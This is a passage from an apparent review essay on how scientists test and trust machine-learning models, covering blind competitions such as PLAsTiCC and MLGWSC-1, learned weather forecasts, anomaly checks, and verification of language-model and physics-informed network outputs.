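Emily Sullivan's *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022) argues that the main obstacle to understanding is *link uncertainty*, a lack of evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon, rather than opacity. A network that recognises skin cancer in photographs can help doctors understand the disease because independent research already links a mole's appearance to cancer. The orbit experiments support her emphasis on evidence but show that the evidence has to match the claim. Newton's law generated Vafa and colleagues' data, so the link between the two was about as close as it could be. Yet the network's accuracy was strong evidence only that it could predict orbits, and almost no evidence about forces.

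In a later paper, Sullivan (2023) compares neural networks to highly idealised models, which can represent something real without resembling it closely. Kieval, in *Deep Neural Networks, Architectural Constraints, and Scientific Representation*, objects that scientists can say what the parts of an idealised model stand for, such as a point that stands for a planet, whereas the individual parameters of a general-purpose network don't stand for anything in particular. Kieval proposes that a network can still represent its subject if its designers built relevant theory into its structure, because this gives them some reason to expect that it has learned something real.

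The contrast between the graph network, whose links stand for forces, and Vafa and colleagues' transformer supports Kieval's argument, but the protein experiments show a limit to it. One of Kieval's examples of good design is AlphaFold 2, whose structure favours geometrically consistent distances between amino acids. That is a reason to trust the geometry of its predictions, but not to expect its successor to predict correctly whether ATP still binds to an altered pocket. Liu and colleagues' two-position transformer is a partial exception in the other direction, because its only built-in physical assumption was that the recent past is enough for prediction.

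Freeborn's "fractured understanding hypothesis" is a middle position. It holds that networks often learn real regularities, but as a patchwork of local rules instead of a few general principles. Training rewards any rule that lowers the loss, and once the patchwork predicts well, training does little to simplify it. Vafa and colleagues' five force laws look like a patchwork of this kind. Freeborn also gives a counterexample, a small transformer that learned to add two numbers and keep the remainder after division by 113. It was trained on 60% of all possible pairs, with a penalty on large parameters, which favours simpler solutions. It soon got nearly all the training pairs right while failing on the others. Much later in training, its accuracy on the other pairs rose sharply to nearly 100%. The hypothesis is plausible, but it allows for both success and failure, so it gives scientists little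 help in predicting where a particular network will fail.

Researchers found the failures with forces, binding sites and energy by checking outputs, without having to look inside the networks. They needed to know enough physics to choose a test that the training data did not already cover, and meteorologists test learned weather models in much the same way. So checking outputs can be enough if scientists use a model only for the kind of prediction they have tested. Gambhir and colleagues similarly accept an opaque surrogate as long as its users know where it is valid. Scientists need more than output checks to claim that a property holds for all inputs or that they have discovered a law. The first claim requires knowing something about the function itself, as with energy conservation, and the second requires being able to state the law.

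These methods are hardest to apply when researchers don't know what to look for, though that is where science has the most to gain. Liu and colleagues knew to look for forces and ellipses. Florian Boge's *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem* (2024) suggests that a network may develop internal structures that function as concepts, including concepts that scientists don't have. The title refers to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner's body language. Boge worries that a network may have found something real that nobody recognises, whereas the usual worry is that it succeeds through irrelevant cues, as Hans did. Researchers can't use a probe to search for a quantity they haven't identified, and if they find an unfamiliar pattern inside an accurate network, they may not be able to tell whether it is a discovery or a shortcut.

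## Blind competitions and models in daily service

Developers are usually the first to test their own model, and they choose the data, the metric and how many times to run the test. Even honest developers can get flattering results this way. Suppose a team builds 100 versions of a classifier, each right 90% of the time, and tests them all on the same 1,000 examples. Each score has a standard deviation of about 0.95 percentage points, and the best of 100 scores is typically 2.5 standard deviations above the true accuracy. The team would then report 92.4% for a classifier that achieves 90%.

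In a blind competition, the organisers keep the test answers secret, fix the metric in advance and score every entry the same way. Entrants therefore can't tune a model to the answers or pick a metric that suits it. But they have no reason to work on anything the metric leaves out, so the metric effectively becomes the design specification for every entry. A model in daily service faces a different blind test, because nobody knows next week's weather when a forecast goes out.

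### One score for many sciences

The Rubin Observatory will record millions of objects that brighten, fade or pulsate, and astronomers can take spectra of only a few of them. In 2018, two of Rubin's science collaborations held PLAsTiCC, a contest to classify the rest from their *light curves*, which are records of brightness over time. *Results of the Photometric LSST Astronomical Time-series Classification Challenge (PLAsTiCC)* (Hložek, Ponder and colleagues, 2020) describes the contest, which drew 1,094 teams on Kaggle, a website for data competitions. The teams received 3.5 million simulated light curves to classify and a training set of about 8,000 other objects with labels, mostly bright and nearby, as in real surveys. For each object, they had to give a probability for each of 15 classes. One class, "Other", had no training examples. It stood for future discoveries and contained four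 kinds of object that the teams were not told about.

PLAsTiCC had dozens of purposes but needed one number to award a prize. An earlier contest had sought only Type Ia supernovae, to measure the expansion of the universe, and its metric rewarded a pure and complete sample of them. In *The Photometric LSST Astronomical Time-series Classification Challenge (PLAsTiCC)*, Malz, Hložek and colleagues (2018) chose PLAsTiCC's metric before seeing any of the contest's data. They invented mock entries with known faults. A "tunnel vision" classifier recognised one class perfectly and guessed at the others, a "cruise control" classifier put everything in one class, and a "subsuming" classifier always mistook one class for another.

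They compared the logarithmic score with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the reported probabilities and the truth. Both ranked the faults in the same order. They also agreed on the best and worst of ten existing classifiers applied to data from the earlier contest. Malz and colleagues preferred the logarithmic score because it reacts more strongly to faults and measures lost information. However, both scores can reward a classifier that does well only on the commonest class, so the team added weights:

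$$L = -\frac{1}{\sum_m w_m}\sum_m \frac{w_m}{N_m}\sum_{n \in m} \ln p_n$$

Here $N_m$ is the number of objects in class $m$, and $p_n$ is the probability that the entry gave to object $n$'s true class. Dividing by $N_m$ makes a class of 100 objects count as much as a class of a million. The weight $w_m$ was 1 for ten classes and 2 for the other five, which included "Other" and *kilonovae*, the glow from colliding neutron stars. Each of these five classes therefore made up 10% of the score. Malz and colleagues say that no one could derive the weights by analysis, because they depend on how much people value knowledge of each class.

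The weights also changed what the best entry would report. For a light curve whose true class probabilities are $p_k$, the output that minimises this loss is proportional to $p_k w_k/N_k$. Suppose that the sky contains 100 kilonovae and a million ordinary supernovae, and that a light curve has a 0.1% chance of being a kilonova. A kilonova counts 20,000 times as much as a supernova, so the best entry would report

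$$\frac{0.001 \times 20{,}000}{0.001 \times 20{,}000 + 0.999} \approx 0.95$$

If an astronomer pointed a telescope at every object with a score like this, 999 out of 1,000 would not be the kind they were looking for. The class-frequency correction for balanced training sets would fix the score, but the astronomer has to know to apply it. Malz and colleagues acknowledge that weights make the score harder to interpret.

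### How the PLAsTiCC winners did

Kyle Boone, then a graduate student at Berkeley, won with a score of 0.685, which is what a model would score by giving the true class a probability of 0.50 every time. Giving all 15 classes equal probability would score 2.71. Boone made the training data resemble the test data by adding copies of nearby objects, altered to be fainter and noisier and to have missing observations. Hložek and colleagues consider this kind of augmentation key to doing well on the full test set.

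The single score hid large differences between classes:

- **Type Ia supernovae.** Boone's classifier typically gave true ones a probability of about 0.8. For Type Iax, a less common relative, it seldom gave the right class much more than 0.15.
- **Kilonovae.** The top three entries gave true kilonovae high probabilities, which a simple classifier built by the organisers did not. But most of the objects that they labelled as kilonovae were something else, as one would expect from the weights.
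- **Superluminous supernovae.** The organisers' simple classifier identified these more reliably than any of the three winners, although it had an easier task because they ran it without the "Other" objects.
- **"Other".** All three winners often confused these objects with ordinary supernovae.

The contest also leaked information about the "Other" class through its public scores. During the contest, Kaggle published each team's score on one third of the test data and used the rest for the final ranking. Teams could submit five entries a day. The top three calculated the probability of "Other" from the probabilities of known classes, without training a model to recognise unfamiliar objects, and adjusted the formula until their public score improved. Every leading team that explained its treatment of "Other" had used the public scores in this way. Rubin will have no leaderboard for undiscovered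 objects, so this part of the contest is weak evidence of how the methods would handle a real discovery. It still affected the prizes, because first and second place would have swapped without the "Other" objects.

The ten leading entries listed by Hložek and colleagues all scored worse on the final data than on the public data, by 0.006 to 0.028. Some of this difference may be only because the final data were harder. The margins between entries were also small. Second and third place differed by 0.0008, and Kaggle did not estimate the uncertainty of the scores. If a double-weighted class had 67 objects in the final data, halving the probability assigned to the correct class for one of them would change the score by 0.001.

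### A month of noise with hidden signals

Schäfer, Zelenka and colleagues organised the first contest for machine-learning searches for merging black holes (*MLGWSC-1*, 2022). Conventional searches use *matched filtering*, which compares the detector data with a large bank of calculated signals, called templates. Four teams entered neural networks. For comparison, the contest included PyCBC, which uses matched filtering, and cWB, which looks for bursts of power that appear in several detectors and uses some machine learning to reject noise.

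Entrants submitted programs instead of answers. The organisers generated the final data after the deadline and ran the networks themselves. They did bend their rules a little, letting two teams fix serious flaws after the deadline and accepting cWB's results late. Each program had to process four data sets, each a month long:

1. Simulated noise with known, constant properties, and signals from black holes that do not spin.
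2. Simulated noise with properties taken from real detectors and unknown to the program, and longer signals from spinning black holes.
3. Noise whose properties also changed over time, and signals from black holes whose orbits wobble.
4. The same kinds of signal in real noise from LIGO's third observing run.

Every program processed each month twice, once with signals added and once without. Anything it reported in the version without signals was a false alarm. If $N$ false alarms rank above some threshold in a time $T$, the false-alarm rate at that threshold is $N/T$. The organisers then counted the added signals that ranked above the same threshold. For signals spread evenly through a sphere of radius $d_{\max}$, the *sensitive distance* is

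$$d = d_{\max}\left(\frac{\text{signals found}}{\text{signals added}}\right)^{1/3}$$

(The contest placed lighter black holes closer, because their signals are weaker, and corrected for this.) This measure is better than accuracy for a search that runs all year. A network that examines one second of data at a time and is wrong only once in 100,000 seconds would still raise about 26 false alarms a month. Working searches send out alerts only at rates of about one a month or lower.

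On the first data set, the best network reached 95% of PyCBC's distance at one false alarm a month. The third and fourth sets differ only in their noise:

| Search | Distance in simulated noise (megaparsecs) | Distance in real noise (megaparsecs) |
|---|---|---|
| PyCBC (matched filter) | 1,577 | 1,544 |
| cWB (excess power) | 1,252 | 1,229 |
| TPI FSU Jena (network) | 1,488 | 0 |
| Virgo-AUTh (network) | 1,241 | 1,092 |
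| CNN-Coinc (network) | 402 | 0 |
| MFCNN (network) | 356 | 650 |

The Jena network was nearly as good as PyCBC in simulated noise but found nothing in real noise at this false-alarm rate, because it ranked glitches above every signal. Its developers had trained it on real noise, so unfamiliar data can't fully explain the failure. Schäfer and colleagues suggest that it was too simple to represent the glitches, unlike Virgo-AUTh's much deeper network. Virgo-AUTh still reached 71% of PyCBC's distance. The number of mergers within range grows roughly with the cube of the distance, so Virgo-AUTh would find about 35% as many.

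The hidden data were also flawed, because the organisers had removed from the real noise only the mergers in the catalogue they used, and later searches found more. *Robustness of Sensitivity Evaluations for Gravitational Wave Detection Algorithms* (Koloniari, Lazaridis and colleagues, 2025) reports 11 further confident detections in the period that supplied the contest's noise. The contest counted a strong response to any of these as a false alarm. At a false-alarm rate of one a month, a single such event can set the threshold, so the contest could penalise a search for detecting real mergers.

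Koloniari and colleagues also tested AresGW, an improved version of the Virgo-AUTh network, on 27 other artificial months. They found notable differences between months and recommend against judging a search on a single month. AresGW did better than PyCBC's entry on the original real-noise month, but that month was public by then, and PyCBC had run in a standard configuration that was not tuned for these signals. AresGW's developers gave no percentage for the improvement because the two results were so close.

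### Learned searches in the fourth observing run

The contest was meant to prepare for the detectors' fourth observing run, from 2023 to 2025. Two neural-network searches, Aframe for mergers and MLy for bursts of any shape, were among those that processed the live data (Sharma Chaudhary, Toivonen and colleagues, 2026, *Low-latency gravitational wave alert infrastructure and new data products for multi-messenger astronomy*).

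Aframe's developers train it on real recordings, which include glitches. They shift one detector's data in time relative to the other's, by more than a gravitational wave takes to travel between them, so that real signals no longer line up but the glitches remain. With many different shifts, they can turn a short recording into years of realistic noise, which also lets them measure false-alarm rates far below one a month.

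Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *AI-enabled gravitational-waves searches for binary neutron stars at optimal sensitivity*, report that Aframe contributed to 23 public alerts during the run, all for black-hole mergers. Template searches also found all 23. By the formula for clean tests, this suggests that fewer than about 12% of such alerts would come from Aframe alone. The agreement is good evidence that Aframe's alerts are reliable, although the searches all used the same detectors and a glitch could trigger false alerts in several at once. These alerts provide no evidence that Aframe finds mergers the other searches miss. For comparison, the template search GstLAL contributed to 250 candidates, according to *GstLAL O4 Online Results* (2026), but it ran for longer and covers lighter objects.

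The live version of Aframe examined 1.5 seconds of data at a time. For black holes above about 25 solar masses it was about as sensitive as template searches, but most of the signal from lighter pairs fell outside its window. Gupta and colleagues have since extended it to neutron stars by compressing their long signals to a few seconds, much as DINGO does. In tests on archived and mock data, the extended version matched template searches and needed only one graphics processor, while template searches use up to 1,000 processor cores. This has not yet been shown on live data, and *A Fast and Scalable Transformer Pipeline for Binary Black Hole Detection* (2026) warns that learned searches can look strong without generalising to new observing conditions.

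### Why early weather models blurred their forecasts

Among learned scientific models in service, weather models have the best-documented record, because forecasters can check their predictions against new measurements every day. Ideally, a model would use today's observations to give the correct probability of every possible state of the atmosphere on each coming day. Conventional forecasters approximate this with an *ensemble*. They run a physical simulation dozens of times from slightly different starting conditions and treat the results as samples of what might happen.

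The first successful learned models, including Huawei's Pangu-Weather and Google DeepMind's GraphCast, were designed more narrowly, to minimise the error between one predicted weather map and the matching map in ERA5. ERA5 is a reconstruction of past weather by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) that combines old observations with a physical model. GraphCast was trained to minimise squared error, which is lowest on average when a model predicts the mean of the possible outcomes. Averaging many sharp weather maps produces a blurred one, so the forecasts lost detail.

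Meteorologists call the cause the *double penalty*. If a forecast puts a storm 200 kilometres from its true position, it loses points for the storm that is missing and again for the storm that is not there. Consider weather patterns of one size, with true strength $b$, forecast strength $a$ and correlation $\rho$ between forecast and truth. The squared error is

$$a^2 + b^2 - 2\rho ab = (a-b)^2 + 2ab(1-\rho)$$

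This is smallest at $a = \rho b$. If the correlation is 0.5, the best-scoring forecast has patterns at half their true strength, and a forecast with full-strength patterns scores no better than one with no patterns. Small patterns fade first because they are the hardest to place.

Subich, Husain and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting*, changed the loss to separate the error in strength (the first term on the right) from the error in position (the second). The second term rewards weak patterns because it shrinks as $a$ does. If it no longer shrinks, the loss is lowest at the true strength. They fine-tuned GraphCast with the new loss, and its *effective resolution*, roughly the size of the smallest patterns it represents realistically, improved from 1,250 to 160 kilometres. Forecasts of tropical cyclone strength and extreme winds also improved.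 The data and the network's structure did not change, so the blur came from the loss.

A sharp forecast is still only one possible outcome. Newer models produce ensembles, and ECMWF trains its own with a version of the *continuous ranked probability score* (CRPS):

$$\text{CRPS} = E|X-y| - \tfrac{1}{2}E|X-X'|$$

Here $y$ is what happened, and $X$ and $X'$ are two independent draws from the forecast. The first term penalises distance from the truth, and the second rewards spread between the draws. Suppose tomorrow's temperature will be 0 or 10 degrees with equal probability. A forecast of 5 degrees scores 5 either way. An ensemble with half its members at 0 and half at 10 scores $5 - 2.5 = 2.5$, which is better. *Hybrid ensemble forecasting combining physics-based and machine-learning predictions through spectral nudging* (2026) explains that this training objective favours skilful ensembles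 whose members vary realistically.

### Storms from nothing, and the missing butterfly

Meteorologists have also tested learned models on situations that never occur, because good scores on ordinary weather don't show whether a model has learned how the atmosphere works. In *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model*, Hakim and Masanam (2023) started Pangu-Weather from averaged, unchanging conditions and added one disturbance at a time. Steady heating in the tropics produced the wind pattern that theory predicts, and waves that spread towards the poles. A disturbance on the jet stream grew into a realistic storm with fronts. When they changed only the pressure field, the winds adjusted to balance it within hours. A weak low-pressure area over the subtropical Atlantic could grow into a hurricane, but not if they removed the moisture from the air. They conclude that the model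 encodes realistic physics.

In *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (2023), Tobias Selz and George Craig found that Pangu-Weather fails to reproduce the butterfly effect. In physical simulations, very small errors in the starting conditions grow very fast at first, which limits how far ahead anyone could predict the weather, even with nearly perfect observations. Tiny errors did not grow this way in Pangu-Weather, so its results wrongly implied that better observations could extend forecasts without limit. When the starting errors were as large as those in today's observations, Pangu-Weather largely agreed with the physical model.

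These results are compatible because they concern different purposes. A forecaster can use such a model to predict Thursday's weather from today's observations, but someone deciding whether to build a better satellite network should not rely on it to estimate the benefit. Researchers are still discussing how much the fault matters, and the full title of *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (2026) raises the question of whether such behaviours are "features or bugs".

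### Hurricanes stronger than any in the training data

The rarest weather often does the most damage but barely affects an average score. In *Can AI Weather Models Predict Out-of-Distribution Gray Swan Tropical Cyclones?* (2025), Y. Qiang Sun and colleagues tested whether a model can forecast storms stronger than any in its training data. They trained one version of the weather model FourCastNet on all the data from 1979 to 2015, another without any data from category 3 to 5 tropical cyclones, and others without these storms in only the North Atlantic or only the western Pacific. They then tested every version on category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

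All versions of the model were about equally accurate for global weather, but the version trained without any strong cyclones could not forecast category 5 storms accurately. Versions trained without strong cyclones from only one ocean could still forecast them there with some skill, so the model could apply what it had learned in one ocean to another. Every version would have passed an acceptance test based on global accuracy. The failure is also a practical concern because a warming climate may produce storms with no precedent anywhere in the record.

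Real training sets do contain strong cyclones. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) evaluates three recent ensemble models on 178 tropical cyclones. Measured by CRPS, the two operational models beat ECMWF's physical ensemble by a wider margin near cyclones than over the globe as a whole. However, the distribution of storm intensities in their forecasts stayed close to ERA5's, even after fine-tuning on more detailed data. ERA5's grid is too coarse to represent the core of a strong cyclone, so its strongest winds are too weak. A better loss function can't fix this, because the models are reproducing their training data correctly.

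Unusual storm paths are another weakness. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) reports that Pangu-Weather predicted cyclone tracks from 2020 to 2024 better than physical models overall, but did worse than they did on the few storms that turned suddenly, such as Typhoon Khanun in 2023.

### Who forecasts record heat better?

In *Physics-Based Models Outperform AI Weather Forecasts of Record-Breaking Extremes* (2026), Zhongwei Zhang and colleagues compared forecasts of record-breaking heat, cold and wind. ECMWF's main physical forecast had smaller errors than the learned models GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi at nearly all lead times. The learned models predicted too few records and made them too mild, and their errors were worse when the old record was broken by a wide margin.

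In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) reached the opposite conclusion for heat over land. Learned ensembles did better than ECMWF's physical ensemble in every region and at every lead time they considered. The learned ensembles missed fewer records and gave more reliable probabilities for extreme temperatures. Weather station measurements confirmed the result. Wessel and colleagues argue that earlier studies reached the wrong conclusion because they compared single forecasts that aim at different quantities.

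A calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose temperatures vary around their average with a standard deviation of 5 degrees. A learned model that minimises squared error produces forecasts that have a correlation of 0.8 with real temperatures but vary only 0.8 times as much, because that gives the lowest error. A physical model's forecasts have a correlation of 0.75 and vary as much as real temperatures do.

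| | Learned model | Physical model |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error over all days | 9 | 12.5 |
| Average forecast when the truth is 20 degrees above average | 12.8 degrees above | 15 degrees above |

The learned model is better overall and worse on record days, although it does exactly what its loss function trains it to do. Selecting days by their outcomes favours the forecast that varies more. So the earlier comparison is a fair warning about using those particular models to predict records, but weak evidence that learned models in general can't predict them.

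The cyclone experiment used the same loss for every version of FourCastNet and varied only the training data, so Wessel and colleagues' argument doesn't explain its result. Their own result also covers only heat, so it doesn't show how learned ensembles handle record cold and wind.

### The European centre's scores through 2026

ECMWF has run learned forecasts alongside its physical ones since 2025. *WeatherNext 3* (2026) describes its learned ensemble, AIFS ENS, as having 50 members that start from the physical ensemble's varied initial conditions and one that starts from the best estimate of the atmosphere's state. The learned system therefore still depends on the physical one, which turns scattered observations into a complete map of the atmosphere.

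*AI and physics-based weather forecasting* (2026) summarises the official scores for wind speed near the ground. The learned ensemble had a significantly better average CRPS than the physical one in the tropics and the northern mid-latitudes at every lead time, but a worse one in the southern mid-latitudes. Statistical correction based on past errors significantly improved the calibration of both ensembles, so neither gives fully reliable probabilities without correction.

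Learned forecasts in daily service have also remained blurry. ECMWF runs a single learned forecast as well, and *Hybrid weather prediction using spectral nudging toward machine-learning forecasts* (2026) finds that it has weaker gradients and less fine structure than a hybrid. The hybrid steers the physical model's large-scale flow towards the learned forecast, while the model's physics produces the detail. Over 644 forecasts between June 2024 and February 2026, this reduced errors in quantities such as temperature and wind near the ground by up to 8%, measured against ECMWF's own maps of the actual weather. Those maps come partly from the same physical model, so the study's other comparison, with weather stations and balloons, is more independent.

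Developers' own comparisons show the same pattern as the official scores. *WeatherNext 3*, for example, reports a generally large gap between learned models and ECMWF's physical ensemble. Fair comparisons can be hard, however. In that paper, copies of ECMWF's forecasts from different sources gave different scores, which slightly disadvantaged the physical ensemble in some tests.

### What a service record adds

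Competitions use fixed datasets, but a model in daily service has to process whatever data arrives. GstLAL reported candidates with a median delay of 15.8 seconds and had an effective uptime of 98% over the first two parts of the run. Astronomers who want to observe the light from a merger need both figures, but the gravitational-wave contest measured neither. PLAsTiCC supplied complete light curves, so it didn't test early classification. Hložek and colleagues point out that astronomers often have to classify an object within days, before it fades.

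A leaderboard ranks each entry alone, but daily service can also show how a model works with others. Aframe's 23 shared alerts and the hybrid weather forecast both provide this kind of evidence.

But a service record can't include mergers that nobody detected. GstLAL identified 88% of the confident events in the final catalogue while the run was in progress, but that catalogue contains only events that some search eventually found. The contest organisers had added about 95,700 signals to their month of real noise, so they knew which ones each program missed. Live detectors currently record a merger every two or three days, so collecting that many would take centuries.

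In gravitational-wave astronomy, results from the contest and from service seem to disagree. The best network in the contest would have found about a third as many mergers as PyCBC in real noise, yet Aframe was about as sensitive as template searches in the next observing run. Much of the difference probably comes from what each test covered. Aframe's claim applies to heavy black holes, while the contest included black holes down to seven solar masses. Aframe is also a later network. In weather forecasting, service scores cover the weather that occurred, which rarely includes an unprecedented storm. The experiment with missing cyclones shows that a model can keep its global score while losing its skill on such storms.

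A model's service record also goes out of date when the model is upgraded. ECMWF upgraded both its physical model and its learned ensemble on 12 May 2026, so the wind scores describe the earlier versions. *AI and physics-based weather forecasting* calls for new comparisons once enough forecasts from the new versions are available.

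## Automatic checks on single outputs

A weather model that is very accurate on average can still be badly wrong about tomorrow. Some scientists therefore add an automatic check that accepts each output, rejects it, or passes it to a person or a slower method. DINGO's importance weights are one such check, but they require a formula for the likelihood, which many models don't have.

Judging a check requires both the share of outputs it accepts and the error rate among those outputs, because a check that defers every output never accepts a mistake.

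### Flagging unfamiliar light curves

The European Space Agency's planned Ariel telescope will study the atmospheres of about 1,000 planets around other stars. When a planet passes in front of its star, its atmosphere blocks more light at some wavelengths than at others, so the depth of the dip in starlight at each wavelength gives a spectrum of the atmosphere. The depth typically varies between wavelengths by 0.01% of the star's light or less, and spots on the star or detector noise can easily hide this variation. Models for Ariel have to learn from simulations, which will differ from the real data in ways nobody has anticipated.

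Simões, Casale and colleagues (2024), in *Operational range bounding of spectroscopy models with anomaly detection*, tested a check that flags cases unlike the training data. Their simulations came from two public competitions. The 2019 set had spotted stars but a perfect instrument, and the 2021 set added the detector's imperfections. To compare the two, they used the 851 planetary systems that appear in both, each with ten patterns of spots. The model being checked was a linear regression that predicted the planet's apparent size at 55 wavelengths from 611 numbers, mostly summaries of the light curves. They chose such a simple model partly because it would fail often, which gave the check failures to detect.

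The check uses an *isolation forest*, which splits the training data at random again and again and counts how many splits it takes to separate one example from the others. Unusual examples need few splits. Simões and colleagues compared three versions:

- **Inputs.** The forest learns what the light curves normally look like.
- **Spectra.** It learns what correct spectra look like, so that it can flag predictions unlike any of them.
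- **Contributions.** It learns how much each input normally contributes to the prediction, measured by Shapley values. In a linear regression, this is the input's coefficient times its distance from the training average, so an odd value in an input that the model ignores raises no alarm.

The regression, trained on 2021 simulations, had a typical error of 0.0061 (as a fraction of the star's radius) on other planets from the same set. On 2019 simulations of unfamiliar planets, the error rose to 0.0084. Rejecting the most anomalous 2% of cases reduced this error by about 20%, so those cases must have contributed more than a third of the total squared error, with a typical error about four times the average.

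The other 98% still had an error of about 0.0067, so the check did not remove all of the error caused by the shift. Anomaly scores correlated only moderately with errors. The contributions version did best overall, but all three performed equally well when they rejected no more than a fifth of the cases. Simões and colleagues took the 2% threshold from the same test results, so a team would need to confirm it on new simulations before using it as an acceptance criterion.

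Any check for unfamiliar data can miss two kinds of error. One is ordinary noise, which Simões and colleagues leave to later work. The other occurs when the correct answer changes but the inputs still look normal. For example, the correct spectra for the same 851 planets differed by 0.013 between the two competitions, which is more than the regression's own error.

In engineering, a *safety cage* is a check that runs beside a model and can veto any of its outputs. The European handbook on machine learning for space missions is part of the effort to develop such designs. For Ariel, the data behind a vetoed output should be kept, because a planet unlike any in the simulations may be the most interesting one to study.

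### Testing a proposed redshift

An unusual input is only a hint of trouble. The spectrum of a galaxy allows a more direct test, because redshift stretches every line by the same factor. If a line leaves the galaxy at wavelength $\lambda_{\text{rest}}$ and arrives at $\lambda_{\text{obs}}$, then

$$z = \frac{\lambda_{\text{obs}}}{\lambda_{\text{rest}}} - 1$$

and all the lines must give the same $z$. Suppose a spectrum has one strong line at 7,454 ångströms (745.4 nanometres). If this is the oxygen line emitted at 3,727, the redshift is 1.0, and a hydrogen line emitted at 4,861 should appear at 9,722. If it is the hydrogen line emitted at 6,563, the redshift is 0.14, and an oxygen line emitted at 5,007 should appear at 5,687. A missing companion line counts against a redshift only if the instrument covers that wavelength and the noise there is low enough.

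Wang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Executable verification through formalized expert reasoning in astronomical spectroscopy*, built this reasoning into a system called FORMA. They based it on interviews with members of the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI) collaboration, who inspect difficult spectra by eye. It works in five steps:

1. Ordinary code finds peaks and troughs in the spectrum, and DESI's template-fitting program, Redrock, proposes 10 to 20 redshifts.
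2. For each redshift, a separate language-model agent compares the expected lines with the detected ones and decides which are really there.
3. An auditing agent compares these claims. It looks for lines that should come in pairs but don't, and for pairs with impossible brightness ratios, and removes lines that look like noise.
4. Another agent chooses the best-supported redshift or concludes that none is good enough.
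5. A final auditor receives the verdict and the list of lines, but not the reasoning, and examines the spectrum again. It rates the verdict's credibility as low, medium or high.

The system uses ordinary code for arithmetic and a language model for judgements. Wang and colleagues gave the model reference documents on each type of object but no detailed rules for rating credibility, so the system is only partly a set of executable rules.

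FORMA's test set was 1,149 spectra that DESI's experts had already classified. When only answers with at least medium credibility were accepted, FORMA gave 331 definite answers and deferred the other 71% of spectra. Of the 331 answers, 95.5% matched the experts' classifications. Accepting low-credibility answers too would have raised the share of definite answers to 70.4% and lowered the agreement to 90.0%. The stricter threshold removed about 65 errors and about 410 correct answers. All 18 high-credibility answers were correct, but by the formula for clean tests, the error rate in that group could still be as high as 15%.

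The 95.5% score is for classifying each object as a galaxy or a *quasar*, a very bright galactic centre powered by a black hole. Calling all 331 objects galaxies would have scored 69%. Redshifts also agreed better with the experts' values when credibility was higher. The experts can be wrong too, because they see Redrock's proposed lines drawn over the spectrum and may mistake noise for a line in the expected place. They gave one galaxy the top quality rating although the signal was only about a third as strong as the noise in the part of the spectrum containing its one usable feature.

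Wang and colleagues also tested the final auditor on altered evidence. They took a quasar that FORMA had classified with high credibility, erased a hydrogen line that such an object should show, and ran the auditor 100 times. It flagged a problem in 97 runs. Its reference documents described the absence of this line as fatal, and when the team deleted that rule, it flagged a problem in 86. The rule helped, but ordinary code applying it to the same list of lines would have flagged the problem every time. When the team instead made the quasar's broad lines too narrow, the auditor flagged a problem in all 100 runs with the rule and 99 without it. Both tests used a single quasar.

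### Checking a telescope's schedule

Schedules are easier to check, because a program can look up most of the relevant facts. Xiao and Wang (2026), in *A Multi-Level Validation and Traceability Framework for AI-Generated Telescope Scheduling Decisions*, had language models decide whether a telescope should interrupt its current observation when an alert arrives. Their framework checks each proposal before the telescope acts on it:

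- **Instrument.** The equipment must be available and the cloud cover acceptable.
- **Astronomy.** The filter must be valid, and the time window must still be open.
- **Calculation.** Ordinary code recalculates quantities such as the angle between two targets.
- **Source data.** Every target and reading in the proposal must exist in the database.
- **Wording.** If the proposal describes interference as frequent, the data must contain more than one instance.

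The model also has to break its reasoning into small steps and identify the data each one relies on, so that the framework can find the step that failed. The framework blocks a faulty proposal and can return the error to the model for another attempt.

Xiao and Wang compared several configurations on 360 cases built from real alerts. A decision is *executable* if it breaks no hard constraint, and *acceptable* if it also serves the highest feasible priority and no other option is clearly better.

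| Scheduler | Executable | Acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 69.2% | 53.1% |
| With checks | 100% | 68.3% |
| With checks and feedback | 100% | 92.8% |
| With checks, feedback and audit of the reasoning | 100% | 94.4% |
| Integer programming, no language model | 100% | 100% |

Using the checks only to block bad plans made every decision executable, but in the two hardest scenarios, which involved competing alerts, the share of acceptable decisions stayed at 5%. Most of the improvement came from telling the model what was wrong.

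Integer programming, a standard method for finding the best plan under fixed constraints, did better than any version of the language model and took 0.024 seconds instead of 184. The definition of "acceptable" may favour this method, since it is itself a kind of optimisation rule. Integer programming also scored 100% in the scenarios with irrelevant and outdated information, so the benchmark offers little support for Xiao and Wang's suggestion that language models could be useful when information is noisy and incomplete.

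### Proofs about networks that solve equations

Many physical laws are differential equations, which relate a quantity to its rates of change. A *physics-informed neural network* learns to solve one of these equations. It takes a position and a time as inputs and might output a temperature. Training reduces the *residual*, the amount by which the output fails to satisfy the equation, which would be zero for an exact solution. But training and ordinary tests calculate the residual only at sampled points.

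Eiras, Bibi and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Error Certification for Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, show that random samples can miss large residuals. For a published network that models pollutants in groundwater, the largest squared residual was 0.0011 among 10,000 random points and 21 among a million. This is consistent with the formula for clean tests, which limits how much of the domain can be faulty (here to about 0.03%) but not how large the fault can be.

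Their method, ∂-CROWN, proves an upper limit on the residual that holds at every point in the domain. It divides the domain into boxes. Inside each box, it encloses every curved function in the network between two straight lines and uses these lines to calculate a limit for that box. The limits are loose in large boxes, so it keeps splitting the boxes with the loosest limits, two million times in these experiments.

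| Equation | Largest squared residual in a million samples | Proven upper limit | Time for the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burgers (simplified fluid flow) | 0.018 | 0.103 | 3 days |
| Schrödinger (quantum waves) | 0.0008 | 0.0056 | 14 days |
| Allen–Cahn (separating alloys) | 10.76 | 10.84 | 8 days |
| Diffusion–sorption (groundwater) | 21.09 | 21.34 | 28 days |

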